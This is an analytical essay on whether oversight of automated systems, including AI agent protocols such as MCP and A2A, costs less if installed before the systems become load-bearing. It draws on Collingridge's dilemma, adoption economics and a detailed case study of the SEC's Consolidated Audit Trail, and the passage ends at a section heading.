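# Why Oversight Is Cheaper to Install Before Automated Systems Become Load-Bearing

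## What does the claim say, and what would count as evidence for it?

Oversight of an automated system is the ability of someone other than its operator to learn what the system is doing and to act on that knowledge. Engineers can build in the means of oversight at the start or add them years later, when businesses and governments already rely on the system. People in technology policy have long argued that adding them later costs more, sometimes so much more that nobody finishes the job. People are making this argument again about AI agents, which have begun to pass tasks to one another across company boundaries.

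The sociologist David Collingridge gave the best-known version of the claim in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that people can control a technology early on but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty*). Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026), in *From TCP/IP to MCP*, apply similar reasoning to the security of the formats AI agents use to communicate. Security problems neglected in the early years accumulate and become more expensive to fix as adoption spreads. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement of research priorities by AI researchers from many countries, warns that the chance to add meaningful controls to agents can shrink a great deal after deployment.

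These are statements of a tendency. A version that evidence could contradict has to be tighter:

> For a given system and level of oversight, making the oversight work costs less in total if the effort starts before the system becomes load-bearing than if it starts afterwards.

The words "a given level" matter because people often demand oversight after a disaster, and then they demand a lot of it. Comparing an extensive late scheme with a modest early one shows only that more oversight costs more. The claim also covers only systems that later became load-bearing. It does not follow that every new system should have oversight from the start, since most never become load-bearing and the money spent overseeing them is lost. Collingridge's other worry, early ignorance, is a direct objection to the claim, because if the first designers record the wrong things, the oversight has to be paid for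 twice.

### Oversight, observability and enforcement

On a toll road, a number plate ties each car to a registered owner. A camera photographs every plate and records the time. At the exit, a barrier stays down until the driver pays.

The plate and camera together provide *observability*, the part of oversight that involves knowing who did what, when and with whom, from records or live signals. The barrier provides *enforcement*, which means blocking or rejecting behaviour that breaks a rule, not just recording it. The barrier works even if nobody knows who the drivers are. Because the camera can't stop anyone, it counts as oversight only if some authority can look up the owner and send a fine.

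The costs also fall on different people. The road's operator can put up a camera alone, but plates work only if every car carries one, and without plates the camera's pictures can't reliably distinguish similar cars. A broken barrier stops traffic, whereas a broken camera loses the operator some records.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines "visibility" as information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used. It proposes getting this information from agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. Software engineers often mean something more internal when they talk about "observability". *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes it as typically involving logs of every model call, tool use and memory access, kept for developers, operators and the agent itself. A company can have extensive logs of this kind and still have no oversight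 if outsiders see nothing.

An *audit trail* is a time-ordered record from which someone can reconstruct a sequence of events. ATIS's *audit trail*, a telecommunications glossary entry, includes reconstruction in its information-security definition, whereas the first definition in NIST's *audit log*, from the US standards institute, requires only a chronological record of system activities. The difference mattered after US share prices collapsed and recovered on 6 May 2010. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the markets, had trading records, but they were too poor to reconstruct the lists of outstanding orders it needed to analyse that day, according to an SEC document quoted by FINRA (2026), the brokerage industry's self-regulator.

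### When a system counts as load-bearing

A system is *load-bearing* when other activities depend on it so heavily that nobody can stop or change it without serious loss. Outsiders can check for this by asking whether a working fallback exists, preferably one that staff have used recently, whether an outage would cause losses within hours, and how many independent parties would all have to act before the system could change. The last check concerns the *installed base*, which is all the equipment, software and users already working with a given version of a system.

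Chan and colleagues describe how AI agents might become load-bearing. Human alternatives, such as hiring a lawyer, become slow and expensive by comparison, so users rely on agents even when the stakes are high. Stopping an agent could then cause cascading failures or put its user at a competitive disadvantage.

The date when a system became load-bearing has to come from signs like these, not from how hard the system was to change later. Calling a system load-bearing because a late change was painful makes the claim true by definition. The number of independent parties comes close to the same problem, because having many parties itself makes late changes harder, so fallbacks and outage losses are safer guides.

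Bucknall and colleagues describe two attempts to replace a network protocol, one completed and one still unfinished. On 1 January 1983 ARPANET, the US Defense Department's research network, permanently disabled its original communication protocol and switched to TCP/IP, the pair of protocols that still underlies the internet. IPv6, the successor to the internet's present addressing protocol, became a standard in 1998 but still serves only about half of internet users. The contrast suggests that replacing a protocol is easier while a network is small, but ARPANET also had a single sponsor, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

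A *retrofit* adds a capability to equipment or software already in use. Lawmakers often soften a retrofit requirement by *grandfathering*, which exempts whatever was in place before a set date. A 1994 US wiretap law did this with telephone equipment. Equipment from before 1995 counted as compliant until the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) agreed to reimburse the carriers for changing it, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2006).

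Other retrofits go through a *control point*, a party or component, such as a web browser, that handles so much traffic that a rule applied there reaches nearly everyone. Bucknall and colleagues count browser warnings about unencrypted websites among the things that made encryption normal on the web. Before that, the technology had been ready for two decades, but most sites had not adopted it.

### Four kinds of cost

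"Cost" in the claim covers four things, which can move separately.

The most familiar cost is engineering cost, which covers designing, building, testing and running the means of oversight. One telephone carrier told the Justice Department's auditors that it had spent about $40 million making its network comply with the wiretap law. Running costs count somewhat against an early start, since oversight that begins sooner has to run for longer.

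Coordination cost is the time and money that independent parties spend agreeing on a common method and adopting it. It arises even when everyone wants the result. Bucknall and colleagues call the underlying difficulty a collective action problem, because a secure protocol may take each party little time or money to adopt but bring that party almost no benefit until the others adopt it too.

They also give a recent example from MCP, a protocol that connects AI agents to tools. In April 2026 the firm OX Security disclosed that MCP's official software passed certain start-up commands to the operating system without checking them. One proposed remedy would have let the software launch only verified tool programs. Every existing program launched this way would then have failed to start until its author published a conforming description. Anthropic, which created MCP, declined, saying that the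 protocol assumes trustworthy settings and that application developers must supply the safeguards. The episode shows that a late fix can involve many parties, but not that their number led Anthropic to decline.

Political resistance comes from people who don't want the oversight. *Social Control of Technological Risks* summarises Collingridge as arguing that groups with an interest in keeping a technology gather around it over time and obstruct control. In practice, political resistance is hard to separate from coordination. The first standards under the wiretap law took ten years to develop and implement, which the Justice Department's auditors blame on long litigation over what the police could require. Some of that time was spent working out a common method, and some was spent fighting over whether carriers should have to provide certain features at all.

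The last kind is harm done while nobody could see, which accumulates while people are still arguing about the other three. It is the hardest of the four to measure, because only the harm that observation would have averted counts. On 6 May 2010, for example, nearly $1 trillion of stock market value temporarily vanished, according to Better Markets (2026), an advocacy group that wants to keep the market's audit trail. A better audit trail would not have stopped the fall, so that sum does not measure the harm done by poor records. But better records would have let regulators explain the fall sooner and perhaps prevent a repetition.

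Oversight also has drawbacks that aren't financial. Chan and colleagues discuss two of them, the loss of privacy and the power gained by whoever holds the information. Both start earlier if oversight is installed earlier.

### AI agents and agent protocols

An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools and other systems, with limited human direction. An *agent protocol* is a shared format for messages between agents and tools, or between agents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects agents to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, lets agents find one another and delegate tasks (Agentic AI Foundation, *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack*, 2026). *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) gives the example of a restaurant manager's agent that reads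 the stock list through MCP, then uses A2A to ask suppliers' agents for prices and delivery times. Singapore AISI describes such protocols as the layer that deployments across organisations are coming to depend on, while the tools for monitoring agents are still mostly confined to individual systems.

One company's records are not automatically linked to another's. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) notes that logs which cross company boundaries need extra information to tie each event to the parties involved. Part of that information is a *trace identifier*, a label carried along a chain of messages so that different parties' records can be joined. On the toll road, it would be the ticket that a driver takes at the entrance and hands in at the exit, which tracks the journey without having to name the driver.

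MCP's specification did not fix the field names for this label until its July 2026 release, although several software development kits were already using them (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The same release marked MCP's own logging feature for retirement and pointed developers to an outside standard. The old feature will keep working for at least a year because people have already built on it, less than two years after MCP's launch.

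### Three histories and their limits as evidence

Three older systems offer a way to test the claim:

- In US stock trading, the SEC responded to the events of May 2010 by requiring a Consolidated Audit Trail, a single record of activity across the stock and options markets, which took almost 14 years to build fully according to SIFMA (2026), a securities industry association.
- In telephony, the wiretap law of 1994 required carriers to make their networks open to court-ordered interception, and Congress set aside $500 million to pay for changing equipment already in place.
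- In internet routing, networks tell one another which addresses they can reach through a protocol with known insecurities, and the main remedy has only recently attained 50% coverage, by Bucknall and colleagues' account.

The three cases are useful together because each involves many independent operators who hand traffic to one another, as agents do, but they differ in who could give orders. The stock market had a regulator with direct authority. Telephony had a statute and a budget, but the industry led the writing of the standards. No one was in charge of routing. If late oversight proved expensive in all three, weak authority alone could not explain it.

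Retrofits that go badly are also well documented, because they leave audits, lawsuits and angry letters behind. A retrofit that takes two engineers a month leaves only a line in a change log, and a system that had oversight from the start leaves nothing to report. Anyone who searches for cases of late oversight will therefore find mostly bad ones, whatever the true average. Bucknall and colleagues give examples of slow internet upgrades that have this defect, because a list of upgrades known to be slow cannot show how often upgrades are slow. They are careful to say that they have not established an existing security deficit in MCP, only that the conditions for one are present.

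No one can rerun history with interception built into digital telephone exchanges from the start. Without that comparison, people can easily blame late installation for costs that have other causes. The Consolidated Audit Trail costs far more each year than the SEC expected in 2016, but the agency's *Seeking Public Input on the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) attributes this partly to trading volumes much higher than anticipated. An audit trail started a decade earlier would have had to store those trades too.

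The sources also have their own interests. FINRA, SIFMA and Better Markets all wrote to the SEC in June 2026 to influence what becomes of the audit trail. Even disinterested auditors found that data was missing. In 2006 the Justice Department's inspector general found that neither the FBI nor the communications regulator knew how much telephone equipment complied with the wiretap law, because carriers had no duty to report it.

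A slow and expensive retrofit is weak evidence on its own. Comparing the price of fitting the same equipment in the factory and in service is much better, though it captures little beyond engineering cost. Comparisons within a single history also help, such as between old and new equipment under one law, or between monitoring and blocking on one network. Cheap late retrofits count against the claim, as do early schemes that their owners had to replace. A control point may explain why a particular late retrofit was cheap, but the case still counts because it would mean that the claim holds only for systems without a control point.

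## Why would the cost rise as more people depend on a system?

The usual answer starts from the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a technology is easy to change only while its harms are still unknown. The dilemma alone doesn't explain why change becomes harder later.

Collingridge's explanation was *entrenchment*. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, describe how a technology that has spread and the technologies around it come to depend on each other, so changing one means changing several. A town that grew up around the car has its shops on the ring road and hardly any buses, so banning cars would mean rebuilding much of the town.

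Collingridge used the term "control cost" for the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision, according to Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. He wanted decision-makers to prefer options with a low control cost or, if nobody can estimate it in advance, those with low fixed costs, because they lose less if such an option fails. He also listed warning signs that a technology will be hard to correct, including long lead times, heavy capital spending and reliance on specialised infrastructure. His advice also applies to the overseers' own equipment. A huge central database of records, for instance, would show most of these warning signs.

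Liebert and Schmidt complain that Collingridge was not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean. Ignorance about a new technology's effects may also end sooner than he supposed. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that new technologies often do harm in familiar ways, so people can predict how a new engine's exhaust will affect the air without long experience of the engine. Regulators still tend to act late, as they did with polluting cars, but they often gain control eventually. Oversight may be an easier case than most, since investigators of almost any incident will want to know who did what, when and with whom, though it's much harder to guess what else they will want.

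### Practical barriers

Bucknall and colleagues divide the obstacles to securing an established protocol into practical and economic ones. Practical barriers are material constraints, such as the price of the work or a loss of speed. Economic barriers arise when the work is feasible but the parties have too little reason to do it. The division also applies fairly well to observability, which, like security, tends to require many independent parties to change shared software.

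The most obvious practical barrier is the number of systems already in use. If adding a monitor to each connected system costs $400, doubling the number of systems doubles the bill. But installing the monitor from the start would also have meant paying for it on every system, so waiting adds to the total only if modifying a system in service costs more than building the same monitor into a new one.

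The cost probably rises because engineers who change a live system have to minimize disruption and check that the changed system still works with the unchanged systems around it. The size of the increase surely varies, and measuring it requires comparing actual costs. A software company that can update every copy overnight may face almost no increase. Owners of short-lived equipment can also avoid the cost of a retrofit by putting the monitor only into new units and waiting for the old ones to wear out, but this leaves some of their equipment unmonitored for several more years.

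Backward compatibility, the requirement that new versions keep working with old ones, also raises the cost. Bucknall and colleagues give an example from MCP. In March 2025 its specification gained an optional way for servers to control who may use them, which relied on client programs registering themselves with a server as they ran. Many server developers didn't have the expertise to implement this correctly. In a study that Bucknall and colleagues cite, Zhou and colleagues found a flaw in 96.6% of the servers they tested. By November 2025, eight months after the specification changed, MCP's maintainers had moved to a different method, but they kept the old one as a fallback so that existing software would not break.

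A fallback like this leaves developers with two methods to maintain, and attackers can keep exploiting the older one. An observability scheme would have the same problem if its protocol still accepted messages without a trace identifier, because anyone who wanted to avoid being traced could omit it. Backward compatibility therefore makes monitoring easier to introduce but makes full coverage harder to achieve. Giving up compatibility can slow adoption. IPv6 does not work directly with the addressing protocol it was meant to replace, and Bucknall and colleagues blame its slow spread on the costs this imposed on early adopters.

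### Economic barriers

Those early adopters ran into a *network effect*, meaning that a product is worth more to each user when more people use compatible products. Two papers by the economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner explain how this can keep everyone on an inferior standard. *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (Farrell and Saloner, 1985) shows that an industry does not get trapped if all firms have the same preferences and complete information. With incomplete information it can get trapped, because a firm that would gladly switch if the others did can't be sure that they will. Farrell and Saloner call this "excess inertia".

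Their later paper, *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986), covers the effect of existing users. If the move to a new standard has to be gradual, the firms that move early bear a disproportionate share of the incompatibility costs because they leave a large network for a small one.

Some invented numbers show how this might work for observability. Suppose a firm pays $100 to label its messages and gains $10 for each other firm whose records it can then join to its own. The first firm to do this loses $100, and the eleventh breaks even. If all 100 firms in the market did it, each would come out $890 ahead, but a firm that looks only at its immediate return has no reason to go first.

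A small difference in cost can determine whether a change spreads. In *Modeling Adoptability of Secure BGP Protocols*, Chan, Dash and colleagues (2006) simulated how the networks that make up the internet might adopt a more secure way of exchanging routes. They started with a few adopters, and in each round, every other network joined if its immediate security benefit exceeded a fixed cost of switching. Below a certain switching cost, every network eventually joined, and above it almost none did. Under one assumption about attackers, the most protective designs could still spread at up to ten times the switching cost that weaker ones could bear. The simulation makes many simplifications, and they warn against using it to predict real adoption. But it suggests that the cost of late oversight might not climb smoothly, since a modest increase in what each party has to pay could stop a scheme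 from spreading.

The first party to adopt a monitored version can lose money even in a small, young network. Growth makes the problem worse mainly because more parties have to believe that the others will move, and because everyone's partners already use the unmonitored version. Farrell and Klemperer, in *Coordination and Lock-In*, describe competition between incompatible networks as unstable at first and sensitive to chance. Later it "tips" towards one network, and newcomers find it hard to enter. A monitored standard therefore has the best chance of winning if it is introduced before the tipping.

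On the other hand, tipping leaves a single dominant standard, and whoever maintains it may become a control point. Farrell and Saloner also identify an opposite danger, "excess momentum", in which early adopters of a new standard may ignore the loss to users stranded on the old one. So a few large firms that adopted a monitored protocol could pull everyone else along, possibly towards a poor design. Network effects make change happen in large jumps, which usually but not always favours whatever is already in place.

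Incentives can be weak even without a network effect. Bucknall and colleagues describe how most website owners long had little reason to encrypt their traffic. The certificates cost money, installing them was notoriously difficult, and leaving a site unencrypted did its owner little direct harm. Websites adopted encryption early for financial transactions because the payment card industry required it. The technology was the same in both cases, so the difference probably came from who demanded encryption.

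Buyers also judge a price against what they already pay. A firm used to an unmonitored service at $10 a month may refuse to pay $11 for a monitored one, even though it would have accepted $11 if the cheaper service had never existed. Bucknall and colleagues count this "anchoring" among the economic barriers but don't estimate its size. Somebody then has to spend money to persuade, subsidise or compel the buyer, even though the monitor itself is no more expensive to build.

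Finally, some people come to depend on not being observed. A broker may earn its margin because customers can't compare what it charges them, and a software company may prefer that nobody counts its failures. Weak scrutiny also makes it easier for those who benefit from it to defend it. In Genus and Stirling's account, Collingridge thought supporters of an entrenched technology escape criticism most easily where monitoring is light or the monitors aren't independent. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes a similar problem in fisheries, where nobody knows exactly how many fish can safely be caught and political pressure pushes the estimates upwards. An operator whose system leaves no records has the same advantage, since nobody can refute its claim that harm is rare.

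Political resistance may weaken with time, though, so of the mechanisms here it is the least certain to raise the cost. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, advocates of control often lose the first round or two and then start winning. As an activity grows, its defenders find it harder to argue that it's too small to matter, and engineers show that controls are feasible at moderate cost.

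### The case for waiting

Early ignorance, the other half of Collingridge's dilemma, also causes losses, and economists have worked out how to calculate them. The idea goes back to *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, in which Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a piece of wilderness when nobody yet knows what it will be worth intact.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forest is worth 100 as farmland. Left standing, it will prove to be worth either 200 or 20, with equal odds. An owner who has to decide today compares 100 with an average of 110 and narrowly keeps the forest. An owner who can wait for the answer keeps it if it turns out to be worth 200 and clears it otherwise, which is worth 150 on average. The extra 40 is the *quasi-option value*, or the value of the information gained by putting off a decision that nobody can reverse. (A full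 calculation would subtract the farm income lost in the meantime.)

Imposing a monitoring standard, like clearing a forest, can be partly irreversible. A regulator who fixes the format of every record in the first year may choose the wrong fields, and firms can't recover the money they spend on complying. If another year of study would reveal the right fields, waiting has a value that a simple comparison of expected costs leaves out.

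Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, qualify the argument for waiting in two ways. First, the value of waiting may still be smaller than the benefit of acting now. Second, the argument depends on where the information comes from. It holds if the information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land, which they call independent learning. But sometimes only development produces the information, as when an oil company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil. This dependent learning strengthens the case for at least some development. How much development it justifies depends on how quickly the information accumulates, since drilling a few wells may reveal nearly as much as developing the whole oilfield.

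Researchers can learn some things about oversight without installing it, by studying incidents in older systems or testing record formats in a laboratory. But investigators may not discover that a crucial field is missing until they try to reconstruct a real event from real records. A trial on a small number of systems might reveal that gap, whereas waiting would not.

Few studies have measured quasi-option value, and their results differ. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, reports on a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica in which quasi-option value mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary valuation of the forest right. A small survey about water quality at Clear Lake in Iowa put a closely related quantity at more than 75% of what people would pay for improvements. Neither result is much help in estimating the value of delay in designing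 a monitoring standard.

The OECD chapter also shows that delay can have irreversible effects. Governments may be unable to recover money spent on controlling climate change, but they may also be unable to reverse the warming that occurs while they wait. Likewise, a firm can't recover what it spent on the wrong monitor, but it also can't go back and record what happened in the years without one. The theory favours whichever course keeps more options open, which could be either acting early or waiting.

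In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) present a more elaborate model, in which each sector of an economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back. The more capable the technology is by then, the more damage it does.

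Nobody in the model knows whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely. If μ is the current estimate of the probability that one is coming and λ is the rate at which it would arrive, μ changes at the rate −λμ(1 − μ). In the numerical illustration, μ starts at 20%, and a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years to arrive on average. Twenty years without a disaster would then lower μ to about 8%.

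The best policy in this model is for sectors to switch gradually, beginning with those where a disaster would do the least damage. In the illustration, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%. Adoption is slower in the second case because faster improvement also raises the potential damage, and a short delay gives up little compared with the large gains still to come. Private firms bear only part of the damage, so left to themselves they switch too soon. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing use of the technology or keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough.

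This model covers how fast to adopt a technology and does not include monitoring. Slow adoption would help with oversight, because the installed base would stay small while people learned what to record. But the model does not support postponing oversight during rapid adoption, because the caution it justifies is slower adoption.

The model also assumes that learning happens at the same speed however many sectors have switched. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) instead uses a two-period model in which wider use in the first period makes any harm more likely to be discovered before the second. Suppose the harm, if it exists, is three times the benefit, and both periods count equally. A planner who can't learn should adopt the technology only if the chance of harm is below one third. One who learns from use and can withdraw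 the technology afterwards should adopt it fully at any chance up to one half. If withdrawal is impossible, there is more reason for caution, and partial adoption may be best.

In both models, the planner grows more confident when no one has found any harm. This is reasonable only if someone would have noticed harm had it occurred. In Gans's model, the chance of noticing harm depends on how widely people use the technology, but in reality it also depends on whether anyone can see what the technology is doing. Millions of people could use an unobserved system for years without anyone tracing a harm back to it, so the absence of known harm would be very little evidence of safety. Some observability therefore has to be in place before waiting can produce the learning that is supposed to justify it.

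### A worked example

The two sides of the argument fit into a simple cost formula. Suppose that regulators can require a monitor on every system in a growing network, and that they have to choose the year t in which to start. The expected cost is

> C(t) = b(N_end − N(t)) + rN(t) + q(t)vN_end

N(t) is the number of systems already connected in year t, and N_end is the number connected at the end. Building the monitor into a new system costs b, and retrofitting it to an existing one costs r. The chance that the chosen standard turns out to be wrong is q(t), and revising it costs v per system. The first two terms add up to the cost of fitting the monitor to every system, and the third is the expected cost of revising the standard.

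All the numbers in this example are invented. The network doubles every year, from 10,000 systems in year 0 to 160,000 in year 4, while b is $100 and r is $400. The chance of choosing the wrong standard falls as people learn.

| Starting year | Systems connected | Chance standard is wrong | Cost of fitting | Total if v = $400 | Total if v = $100 | Total if v = $50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 50% | $19m | $51m | $27m | **$23m** |
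| 1 | 20,000 | 25% | $22m | $38m | **$26m** | $24m |
| 2 | 40,000 | 10% | $28m | **$34.4m** | $29.6m | $28.8m |
| 3 | 80,000 | 5% | $40m | $43.2m | $40.8m | $40.4m |
| 4 | 160,000 | 0% | $64m | $64m | $64m | $64m |

Delay always raises the cost of fitting, because each system that connects before the start adds $300, the difference between r and b. But the best year to start also depends on the cost of revision. At $400 a system, starting in year 0 carries an expected revision bill of $32 million, and waiting until year 2 is cheaper. At $100 the best year is year 1, and at $50 it is year 0.

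Waiting from year 0 to year 1 lets another 10,000 systems connect without a monitor, which adds $3 million to the cost. It also lowers the chance of error by 25 percentage points, which saves $16 million if v, the cost of revision per system, is $400, but only $2 million if v is $50. The two effects balance when v is $75. In later years, far more systems connect each year and there is less left to learn, so waiting from year 2 to year 3 pays only if revision costs more than $1,500 a system, nearly four times the price of the retrofit.

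There is therefore more reason to install a monitor early if it will be easy to revise. This applies Collingridge's preference for correctable decisions to the monitor itself. Designers can partly control how easy revision will be. For example, a record format with a version number and room for extra fields is easier to revise than one built into hardware, provided operators can update it remotely.

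The result also depends on how people learn. The table assumes independent learning, in which q falls even if nobody uses a monitor. If q stayed at 50% until somebody used one, waiting would achieve nothing. With v at $400, the totals would be $51 million, $54 million, $60 million, $72 million and $96 million, and year 0 would be cheapest. A trial might be cheaper still. Fitting the monitor to 500 systems at $400 each would cost $200,000, which would be good value if it taught people most of what they need to know.

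Slowing adoption would also change the cost. If regulators held the network at 10,000 systems until year 2, while q fell as in the table, starting then would cost $25.4 million instead of $34.4 million. Regulators would have to weigh the $9 million saving against what the 30,000 delayed systems would have been worth to their users.

The formula leaves out the difficulty of getting many parties to agree. If that difficulty grows with the network, r should rise over time, and the table makes waiting look better than it should. The formula also makes starting early look too good, because it omits the running costs of the extra years and assumes the network will grow to 160,000 systems.

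It also leaves out the harm done during the unobserved years. With v at $400, starting in year 2 is $16.6 million cheaper than starting in year 0. If a monitor would have averted more than that much harm in those two years, starting in year 0 would have been cheaper.

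## What did it take to build a full audit trail for automated stock markets?

US regulators set up several partial records of stock trading from the 1980s onwards, as trading moved onto computers. They did not propose a single record of the whole market, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), until 2010. Much of CAT's large cost overrun has explanations other than its late start, so the overrun and the long delay are weaker evidence than they seem that late oversight is expensive.

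### What regulators could see before 2010

For decades the SEC investigated suspicious trading by sending brokers a questionnaire on blue paper. An electronic version replaced it in the late 1980s but kept the name "blue sheets," according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026).

Blue sheets cover only completed trades, so they can't reveal *spoofing*, in which a trader places large orders, waits for the price to react and then cancels them. They also left out the time of each trade, as the SEC (2012) pointed out when it adopted the rule that created CAT.

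Two later systems did record orders, and both resulted from enforcement cases. In 1996 a settlement with the SEC required FINRA's predecessor to build the Order Audit Trail System (OATS) for stocks listed on Nasdaq. In 2000 another settlement required a group of exchanges to build a similar trail for options, contracts that give the holder the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price.

Investigators had trouble merging these records. Matching two databases requires a shared field, such as an order number, but often there wasn't one, or it was too coarse to identify a single order. Each trail also had its own format, and translating between formats introduced errors. The trails didn't identify customers, so if one person sent orders through two brokers, regulators might see two unrelated traders. By 2011 FINRA had extended OATS to every exchange-listed stock, but the SEC still found that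 assembling a picture of the whole market was slow and error-prone.

These older trails make it harder to treat CAT as late oversight of an unwatched market. OATS was a fairly early attempt, but it recorded too little once orders began to pass through many trading venues. Its designers had to satisfy a settlement about one market and had no obvious reason to plan for others. Brokers paid for years to report to OATS, which FINRA shut down in September 2021, and then paid again to report to its replacement. This loss fits Collingridge's worry about early ignorance well.

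### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices that had already fallen about 4% dropped another 5% or 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. A few shares traded at a cent and others at $100,000.

Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures markets, published their joint account on 30 September, nearly five months after the crash. They linked the start of the fall to an automated program that was selling about $4.1 billion of stock index futures for a single investor. The gaps in the SEC's trading records explain at most part of that delay, because the staff also had to interview traders and interpret the data.

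CAT would have helped with only part of this investigation. It covers stocks and options but not futures, so it would not include the large sale the staff identified. For stocks and options, investigators would now have linked records of every order within about a week.

### Fourteen years from proposal to completion

The SEC proposed CAT on 26 May 2010, 20 days after the crash. The proposal was so detailed that the SEC's staff had probably started working on it before the crash. Exchanges and brokers would have had to report every order, change, cancellation and trade in real time and in a uniform format. Each order would have carried a single identifier from beginning to end, and each customer would have had one too. The SEC estimated that the system would cost about $4 billion to create, based mainly on average costs for very large market systems built from scratch.

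Only two of the 64 comment letters opposed the idea, but many objected to the terms. The rule the SEC adopted in July 2012 was looser than the proposal. Firms could wait until 8 a.m. on the next trading day to report, and the exchanges could allow more than one format. Orders no longer needed a common identifier, as long as the central database could link the records afterwards.

Without real-time reporting, regulators can use CAT to study a crash only after it happens. Giving it up, however, let the exchanges build on systems they already had. The SEC said that its $4 billion estimate might therefore no longer apply, and it put off a new one until it had a detailed plan to assess.

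The exchanges and FINRA had to write that plan together, and the SEC approved it in November 2016. The exchanges later wrote off their first contractor Thesys's work, which had cost about $73 million in 2016 dollars, according to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026). A FINRA subsidiary took over in February 2019, and brokers started reporting in stages. In May 2020 the SEC set the exchanges four deadlines and limited what they could recover from brokers if they missed them. The exchanges declared CAT fully implemented on 15 July 2024.

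Adopting the rule took a little over two years, producing and approving the plan took another four years and four months, and building the system then took seven years and eight months. Nearly half of the 14 years went to rule-making and negotiation, which better engineering could not have shortened much.

### How CAT links an order's records

Suppose a customer asks Broker A to buy 1,000 shares. Broker A passes the order to Broker B, which sends an order for 600 shares to one exchange and an order for 400 to another. Each firm gives the order its own number, but at every handover the sender and receiver report matching details that identify the handover.

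The central database matches these reports one handover at a time, from the customer's request to the final trades. It then gives every event in the chain the same CAT order number. CAT's plan calls this a "daisy chain". If a firm reports a wrong number, the chain breaks at that point and the firm has to send a correction.

Firms report by 8 a.m. on the day after the trade and receive notice of basic errors by noon. Regulators can see the raw records on the second day. Firms send corrections by the third day, and regulators get the corrected, linked records by the sixth.

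A common identifier would have made much of this matching unnecessary, but brokers and exchanges would have had to change their existing software to accept it and pass it on. The SEC avoided that disruption by letting the database repeat the matching every day. It similarly let firms keep their different data formats and had the database convert them. SEC staff say this conversion uses computing power and can make the data harder to interpret. The late start probably did raise costs here, because the systems already in use made a common identifier and format hard to introduce.

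### Testing the overrun

In 2016 the SEC expected CAT to cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The first budget for 2025 was more than $248 million, over four times as much. After several rounds of cuts, the budget for 2026 is about $156 million.

The 2016 figure was already an estimate for a late system, so the gap between it and the later budgets measures how wrong the forecast was, not how much the lateness cost.

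The forecast was wrong partly because there was far more to record than planned. The plan assumed about 14.6 trillion records a year, but 154 trillion events arrived in 2024. The 2016 estimate works out to about $3.80 per million expected records, and the first 2025 budget to about $1.60 per million events at the 2024 volume.

The units may not match exactly, because a "record" in the plan may not be the same thing as an "event" in the later count. The SEC also publishes counts of daily messages, and for 2024 these add up to only about 97 trillion over the year. But the cost per message is still well below the forecast on this lower count:

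| Year | Running cost (2016 dollars) | Messages per trading day | Cost per million messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 estimate | $55.8m | 58bn | $3.82 |
| 2021 | $126.1m | 202bn | $2.48 |
| 2022 | $150.8m | 311bn | $1.92 |
| 2023 | $148.6m | 311bn | $1.90 |
| 2024 | $168.0m | 384bn | $1.74 |
| 2025 | $143.2m | 562bn | $1.01 |

The last column assumes 252 trading days a year, and the 2025 message count comes from the first half of that year.

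A falling cost per message doesn't prove that CAT was run well, because computing tends to get cheaper and some costs are fixed. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, told the SEC that unexpected volume did not adequately explain the overrun, because the budget had started to fall while trading was still at record levels. The SEC replied that from 2021 to 2024 the running cost had moved broadly in line with the number of shares and options traded. Both can be right, because more trading raised the cost and the rules for handling each message determined by how much.

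Options show how much those rules matter. Market makers, the firms that continuously offer to buy and sell, revise their quotes all day, and in 2025 their options quotes made up almost two-thirds of the messages in the table. In December 2024 the SEC let CAT process and store these quotes less thoroughly. In 2025 it relaxed the deadlines for linking orders and the rules on reprocessing late records.

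The SEC projects that CAT would have cost about $204 million in 2026 without the savings made since 2024, and should cost about $117 million with them, again in 2016 dollars. The savings remove more than half of the excess over the 2016 estimate. However, the projection extends the growth of earlier years, and some of the savings come from doing less. Markets Media's *SEC Deletes CAT Data Older than Three Years* (2026) describes changes of this kind that the SEC approved in March 2026. Keeping data for less time lowers the cost but also somewhat reduces oversight.

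The cost of building the central database was much closer to the forecast. It came to $58.6 million in 2016 dollars between 2019 and September 2025, within the bidders' estimates of $37.5 million to $65 million. Including Thesys's abandoned work would raise the total to about $131 million, twice the top of that range. It would be hard to blame that loss on the project's late start, because a contractor could have failed just as easily on an earlier project.

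### Who decides and who pays

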